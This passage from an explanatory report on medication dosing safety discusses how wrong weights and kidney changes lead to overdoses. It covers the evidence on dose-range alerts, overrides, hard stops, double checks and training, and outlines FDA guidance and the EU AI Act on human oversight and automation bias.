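A wrong weight is harder to detect because the usual checks can confirm the wrong dose. Suppose someone weighs a 15 kg four-year-old in pounds and enters 33 as kilograms. At 15 mg/kg, the software proposes 495 mg of paracetamol. A nurse who repeats the calculation with the recorded weight gets the same answer, but the child would receive 33 mg/kg. The nurse can catch the error by looking at the child, since few four-year-olds weigh 33 kg, or by weighing the child again. Medical Xpress (2009) reports that a mistake of this kind led to gross overdoses of three heart drugs and sent a patient into cardiac arrest.

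In adults, the same error can also hide kidney failure. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority, a state agency that collects incident reports, points out that the Cockcroft–Gault formula for kidney function needs an accurate weight. Suppose a patient weighs 60 kg (132 pounds) and her creatinine clearance is really 25 ml per minute. If her weight is recorded as 132 kg, the formula gives a clearance of 55, well above 30, the level below which the enoxaparin dose should be reduced. The software would then recommend 132 mg twice a day instead of 60 mg once a day, which is more than four times the correct daily dose. Both the dose per kilogram and the kidney estimate would look acceptable on the screen.

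A dose can also become wrong after it has been properly checked. If a patient's kidneys fail on the third day of enoxaparin, the order, syringe and box are the same as on the first day, when the dose was right. The doses she has already had safely are then no evidence that the next one is safe. Creatinine rises late, so a nurse may need to compare the latest result with earlier ones and notice that the patient is passing less urine.

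## Safeguards and how well they work

If a patient's kidneys fail on the third day of enoxaparin, a program can check the order against the new creatinine result as soon as the laboratory reports it, and warn the doctor. But the warning prevents an overdose only if the doctor reads and acts on it.

Some safeguards help staff notice a wrong dose, some make them more willing to object, and a few stop the order even if nobody notices or objects. Researchers have tested alerts and near-blocks in randomised trials, and double checks in simulations. There is much less evidence on asking clinicians for their own estimate first, showing the software's uncertainty, or planting errors for practice. For dosing, these are still mostly proposals.

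### Dose-range checks and overrides

A dose-range check compares the ordered dose with stored limits, ideally adjusted for the patient's weight, age and kidney function. If the dose exceeds them, the system warns the prescriber or blocks the order. A warning can help a prescriber who hasn't noticed the error, but does little to stop one who knows the dose is high and thinks she has a reason for it.

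*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review, found seven studies in which the effect of dose-range checks could be separated from that of other alerts. The checks improved prescribing in six of them. Much of the evidence it reviewed is weak. Across all kinds of alert, 50 of 56 non-randomised studies reported a benefit, compared with 8 of 13 randomised trials, and only 12 of the non-randomised studies allowed for seasonal changes.

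Clinicians override most dose alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates for dose alerts of 82% to 96.8%. Many of these overrides may be sensible. *Evaluation of harm associated with high dose-range clinical decision support overrides* (Wong, Rehr and Seger, 2019) examined alerts about maximum doses in intensive care and judged almost 90% of the overrides appropriate. Insulin, which patients need in widely differing amounts, was the drug most often involved.

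In a second intensive care study in Poly's review, only 43.9% of dose overrides were judged appropriate. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports a rate of 29.4% for alerts about drugs and kidney function, from a sample of 289 overrides. The table converts these results into rounded outcomes per 100 alerts.

| Alerts | Accepted | Overridden appropriately | Overridden inappropriately |
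|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum dose, intensive care | 7 | 83 | 10 |
| Dose, second intensive care study | 3 | 42 | 54 |
| Kidney function, outpatients | 22 | 23 | 55 |

In the first study, at most 17 alerts in 100 were justified, so the main problem was false alarms, and the hospital needed better limits. In the other two, more than half of all alerts were justified warnings that clinicians dismissed. It is unclear why the two intensive care studies differ so much, since they collected data in overlapping months and the reviewers within each study agreed closely.

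An override doesn't always mean that the patient received the original dose. Clinicians commonly gave "Will adjust dose as recommended" as a reason for overriding dose alerts, and reviewers could count such overrides as appropriate. In these cases the alert may have worked by prompting the clinician to change the dose.

Dismissing an alert takes little time. In *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing*, doctors took a median of 7 seconds to acknowledge an alert about the choice of antibiotic. At that rate, doctors would spend about 12 minutes on 100 dose alerts, or less than two minutes for each alert accepted in Wong's study. The greater harm probably comes from the habit of dismissing alerts, which seems to have contributed to the San Francisco overdose.

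### Interrupting or blocking the prescriber

An interruptive alert covers the order until the prescriber responds, while a passive one appears on the screen without requiring a response. In *Making electronic prescribing alerts more effective* (Scott, Shah and colleagues, 2011), 24 junior doctors each completed 30 simulated prescribing tasks, with interruptive alerts, passive alerts or none. Both kinds of alert reduced errors, but the odds of an error were about 3.6 times as high with passive alerts as with interruptive ones.

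Requiring a response to alerts worked less well in a real hospital. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested alerts about prescribing the anticoagulant warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers, a combination that can cause bleeding. Prescribers dropped the drug after 25% of the alerts that required a response and 28% of the passive ones. Scott's doctors saw alerts in only a single session, so the simulation could not test whether doctors who see them every day on a ward would learn to click through them.

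A stronger barrier changed behaviour more. Penn Medicine describes a trial of a "nearly hard stop" against prescribing warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic Pablo took. Clinicians responded as intended to 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. The university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients had gone without a drug when they needed it, although none were harmed.

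Doctors sometimes need to prescribe that drug combination, but they hardly ever need to give ten times the usual dose of dalteparin. A block on tenfold doses should therefore delay treatment for fewer patients than a block on a drug combination, if a pharmacist can lift it quickly. A block set just above the usual vancomycin dose would be much riskier, because some patients need far more. These conclusions about dose blocks come from reasoning about the drugs, not from a trial.

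Hospitals can set stronger barriers against more dangerous orders. *Effects of a computerized feedback intervention on safety performance by junior doctors*, by Redwood, Ngwenya and colleagues, describes an English teaching hospital whose system has four levels. It blocks some orders outright, requires a password for others, requires the prescriber to tick a box for less serious ones, and otherwise only displays information.

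Another option is to make the prescriber type an out-of-range dose a second time. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes a children's prescribing system whose designers preferred this to asking for a reason, because a prescriber can have a good reason for exceeding the limit and still mistype the number. Felicity's doctor, who intended 1,500 units, would probably have noticed the error if he had been made to type 15,000. Pablo's doctor would have typed 160 again, because her mistake was in the unit. To have a chance of catching it, she would have needed to retype the total, 6,176 mg. The paper explains how the safeguard works but reports no trial of its effect on errors.

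A hospital can also limit the software's menu to suitable doses. Baysari and Raban (2019) point out in *The safety of computerised prescribing in hospitals* that this can prevent a tenfold overdose. This safeguard does not depend on the prescriber's vigilance, but someone has to choose the right options for each group of patients. They cite a study of two Sydney hospitals in which electronic prescribing cut errors by more than half. Most of the improvement was in incomplete or illegible orders, and the systems did less to prevent wrong doses and wrong drugs.

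### Flagging doses that are unusual for similar patients

A program can learn from past orders what similar patients usually receive and flag doses far outside that pattern, instead of using fixed limits. This might help staff notice an error with a drug that has no set limit, such as dalteparin at Felicity's hospital.

Suppose again that two-thirds of correct doses lie between 0.7 and 1.4 times the usual dose. If the program flags only the highest 1 in 1,000 correct doses, its limit will be about three times the usual dose. It will catch nearly every tenfold overdose but only about 13% of twofold ones. If 1 order in 10,000 is a tenfold overdose, the program will still raise about ten false alarms for each tenfold overdose it catches.

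The result also depends on how the program defines "similar" patients. A program that compares patients only by age and weight will treat enoxaparin 80 mg twice a day as normal in someone with kidney failure. If a faulty default has given every patient the same wrong dose for a year, that dose will look normal too. A large vancomycin dose will trigger an alert even when it is right for a patient who clears the drug very quickly.

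Researchers often evaluate such programs by asking reviewers whether a sample of alerts made clinical sense. This measures false alarms but not missed errors. To measure missed errors, researchers would need to plant wrong doses or review orders that the program passed.

### Two people checking

In an independent double check, the second person looks up or works out the dose without knowing the first person's answer, so they can catch an error the first person missed. In a primed check, the first person says what the dose should be and the second confirms it. This may add only reassurance, which makes the next person less likely to object.

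In the sepsis simulation described earlier, single checks caught 9% of wrong doses and double checks caught 33%, which still left two-thirds undetected. Two nurses who each independently caught 9% would together catch about 17%. The 33% may be due to chance in a small trial, or the nurses may have helped each other think.

The simulation did not establish that independent checks work better than primed ones. The observations by Westbrook's team did not settle the question either, because the nurses rarely checked independently. The case for independent checks therefore rests mainly on the reasoning that a second person who already has the first person's answer will accept any error in it.

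Double checks take far more staff time than alerts. Suppose 1 dose in 100 is wrong and a second nurse raises detection from 9% to 33%. The ward must then do about 420 double checks to catch one more wrong dose. At two minutes each, those checks take 14 hours of the second nurse's time. That time may be well spent on heparin or chemotherapy, but it is harder to justify for paracetamol tablets. On a ward with two registered nurses, a rule that covers too many drugs will encourage staff to sign without checking.

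### Estimating the dose first

A clinician can write down the dose or range she expects before the software shows its recommendation. She can then compare the two, and a large difference gives her a reason to stop. This could make her more likely to notice a discrepancy and require her to justify ignoring it.

Existing experiments show that having clinicians choose a dose before they see the software's advice is not a complete remedy. The Imperial doctors stopped 83% of the extreme recommendations, but all of them chose their own doses first, so nobody knows how they would have done otherwise. Goddard's general practitioners also answered first, yet when the software's advice was wrong, they gave up a correct prescription about one time in three.

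Writing down an estimate may also make people too attached to it. The Mayo Clinic pharmacists usually kept their own vancomycin dose when it differed from the software's. If the software is more accurate than the clinician, this habit will cause errors. A sensible compromise would be to require a closer look whenever the two doses differ by more than a set amount, but let the clinician decide which dose to use.

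Requiring prescribers to estimate the dose before seeing the software's recommendation would have helped Felicity's doctor, who had already worked out 1,500 units when the system offered him 15,000. It would not help a doctor who forgets to account for her patient's kidney function, because her estimate and the software's dose would agree. A trial could randomly assign prescribers to estimate before or after seeing the recommendation, and include unusual but correct doses as well as wrong ones.

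### Showing uncertainty and the relevant facts

Dosing software usually gives a single number, although the estimate behind it may be quite uncertain. In the earlier vancomycin example, patients' clearance typically varied by 30% around the predicted value. Before any blood level was measured, the software proposed 1,350 mg a day, but by the same simplified model the patient could plausibly have needed anywhere from about 750 to 2,430 mg. After one level, the proposal rose to 1,850 mg and the range narrowed to about 1,420 to 2,410 mg. If the software showed these ranges, the clinician would see that an early blood test is worth doing.

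However, an uncertainty display would not reveal a wrong input. If someone enters the patient's weight in pounds as kilograms, the software will propose about 2,800 mg, with a range just as narrow in proportion to the dose. A clinician who assumes the range accounts for every possible error may become more confident in an overdose. The trials of vancomycin software compared it with conventional dosing, not one display with another, so they can't show whether ranges improve decisions.

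A link to the formulary or kidney result makes checking quicker. But Lyell's students, who had easy access to a drug reference, opened the page for the dangerous medicine in only 15.4% of scenarios where the software failed to flag it. A link gives clinicians little reason to check a dose that looks normal. Displaying the information in the order itself may be better. Felicity's nurses would have had less arithmetic to do if the order had shown 987 units/kg beside the formulary's 100.

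Alerts that connect drugs with laboratory results offer some indirect support for this idea. In the 2025 review, they improved prescribing in 9 of the 11 studies that could isolate their effect. But the review also cites a study in which alerts did not significantly reduce unsuitable doses for patients with kidney failure. Clinicians often override kidney alerts, which suggests that they do not always act on the right information when they are shown it.

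### Training and feedback

Regular practice without the software should preserve the ability to calculate a dose and is a reasonable precaution against deskilling. However, findings from the colonoscopy studies conflict on whether skill declines at all, and they can't show how much practice clinicians would need to maintain their knowledge of doses. Practising arithmetic also does little for a prescriber who can calculate an enoxaparin dose correctly but has stopped looking at kidney results.

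Teaching people about automation bias had mixed results in Goddard's review. The Pakistani physicians did worse with flawed advice than with accurate advice, even after their course on AI.

Hospitals could plant wrong doses in exercises with invented patients and tell staff afterwards which ones they missed. This would let staff practise recognising wrong doses and make errors seem less rare. The exercises should include doses that are wrong by a factor of two, doses that are wrong only because of a patient's blood result, and unusual doses that are correct. If every unusual dose were wrong, staff could score well just by objecting more often.

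Planted errors would also measure how well the safeguard works, though not very precisely for one person. A nurse who catches 8 out of 10 planted errors could have a true detection rate from about 44% to 97%. If thirty nurses each judged ten wrong doses, the hospital could estimate the whole group's detection rate to within roughly 5 percentage points, or a somewhat wider margin because one nurse's answers tend to resemble each other.

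Redwood and colleagues ran a randomised trial of feedback on real orders. For four months, they sent 42 junior doctors a weekly link to a personal dashboard showing how each had responded to warnings and laboratory alerts, while 44 other doctors received no automated feedback. The dashboard had no significant effect on how often doctors triggered prescribing warnings. Among first-year doctors with the dashboard, the share of laboratory alerts ignored fell from 54% to 29%, compared with a fall from 48% to 47% in the control group. Redwood and colleagues regard this as weak evidence because only one of several measures improved.

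Feedback on overrides could also train the wrong habit. A doctor who hears only that she overrides more alerts than her colleagues may start accepting false alarms. She would learn more if she were told which overridden doses a pharmacist later judged wrong, and why.

### What American and European rules require

US law treats some clinical software as a medical device and exempts the rest. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it decides which software counts as a device in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 to replace its 2022 version and made a minor correction on 29 January, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

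In its guidance, FDA defines automation bias as people's tendency to over-rely on suggestions from an automated system, and describes errors of both commission and omission. It says the bias increases when a decision is urgent. To be exempt from regulation as a device, software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. FDA recommends identifying the inputs, explaining the method in plain language and pointing out missing or unexpected data. It does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet this condition, so a program that set noradrenaline doses during a crisis would still be regulated as a device.

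A program that recommends one specific treatment also normally counts as a device. FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. However, the National Law Review notes that the guidance doesn't explain how the agency will judge this. That leaves some doubt about how FDA will treat software that proposes a single dose.

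The guidance is not binding and does not require evidence that users can detect wrong recommendations. It says only that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases to find out whether clinicians can review the basis for the advice. A clinician could understand that basis and still miss an error in the patient's weight. Software that counts as a device must meet other requirements, which this guidance does not cover.

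The FDA has not yet settled its policy on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. On 18 August 2026 it released a discussion paper with 26 questions, which is neither draft nor final guidance (Lenz 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). The agency received hundreds of comments, and in early November it still had to develop the policy (Reuter 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

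In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, disregard its output and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires that they be enabled to remain aware of automation bias. It sets no minimum rate at which they must detect errors, and does not specifically require makers to test users with wrong outputs.

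These duties do not apply yet. Cooley reports that an amending regulation postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The later date would probably apply to high-risk dosing AI sold as a medical device. The Act probably does not cover a plain default dose or fixed formula, although the overdoses in England and San Francisco both involved such software.

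Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose that when software prepares an order ready to carry out, it should release the order only after a clinician gives explicit, informed authorisation for that case. Felicity's pharmacist gave explicit approval for a particular patient without doing her usual calculation, so an authorisation rule would need some way to tell whether the person approving a dose had checked it. Liu and Liu call for independent evaluation of their proposal's effects on care.
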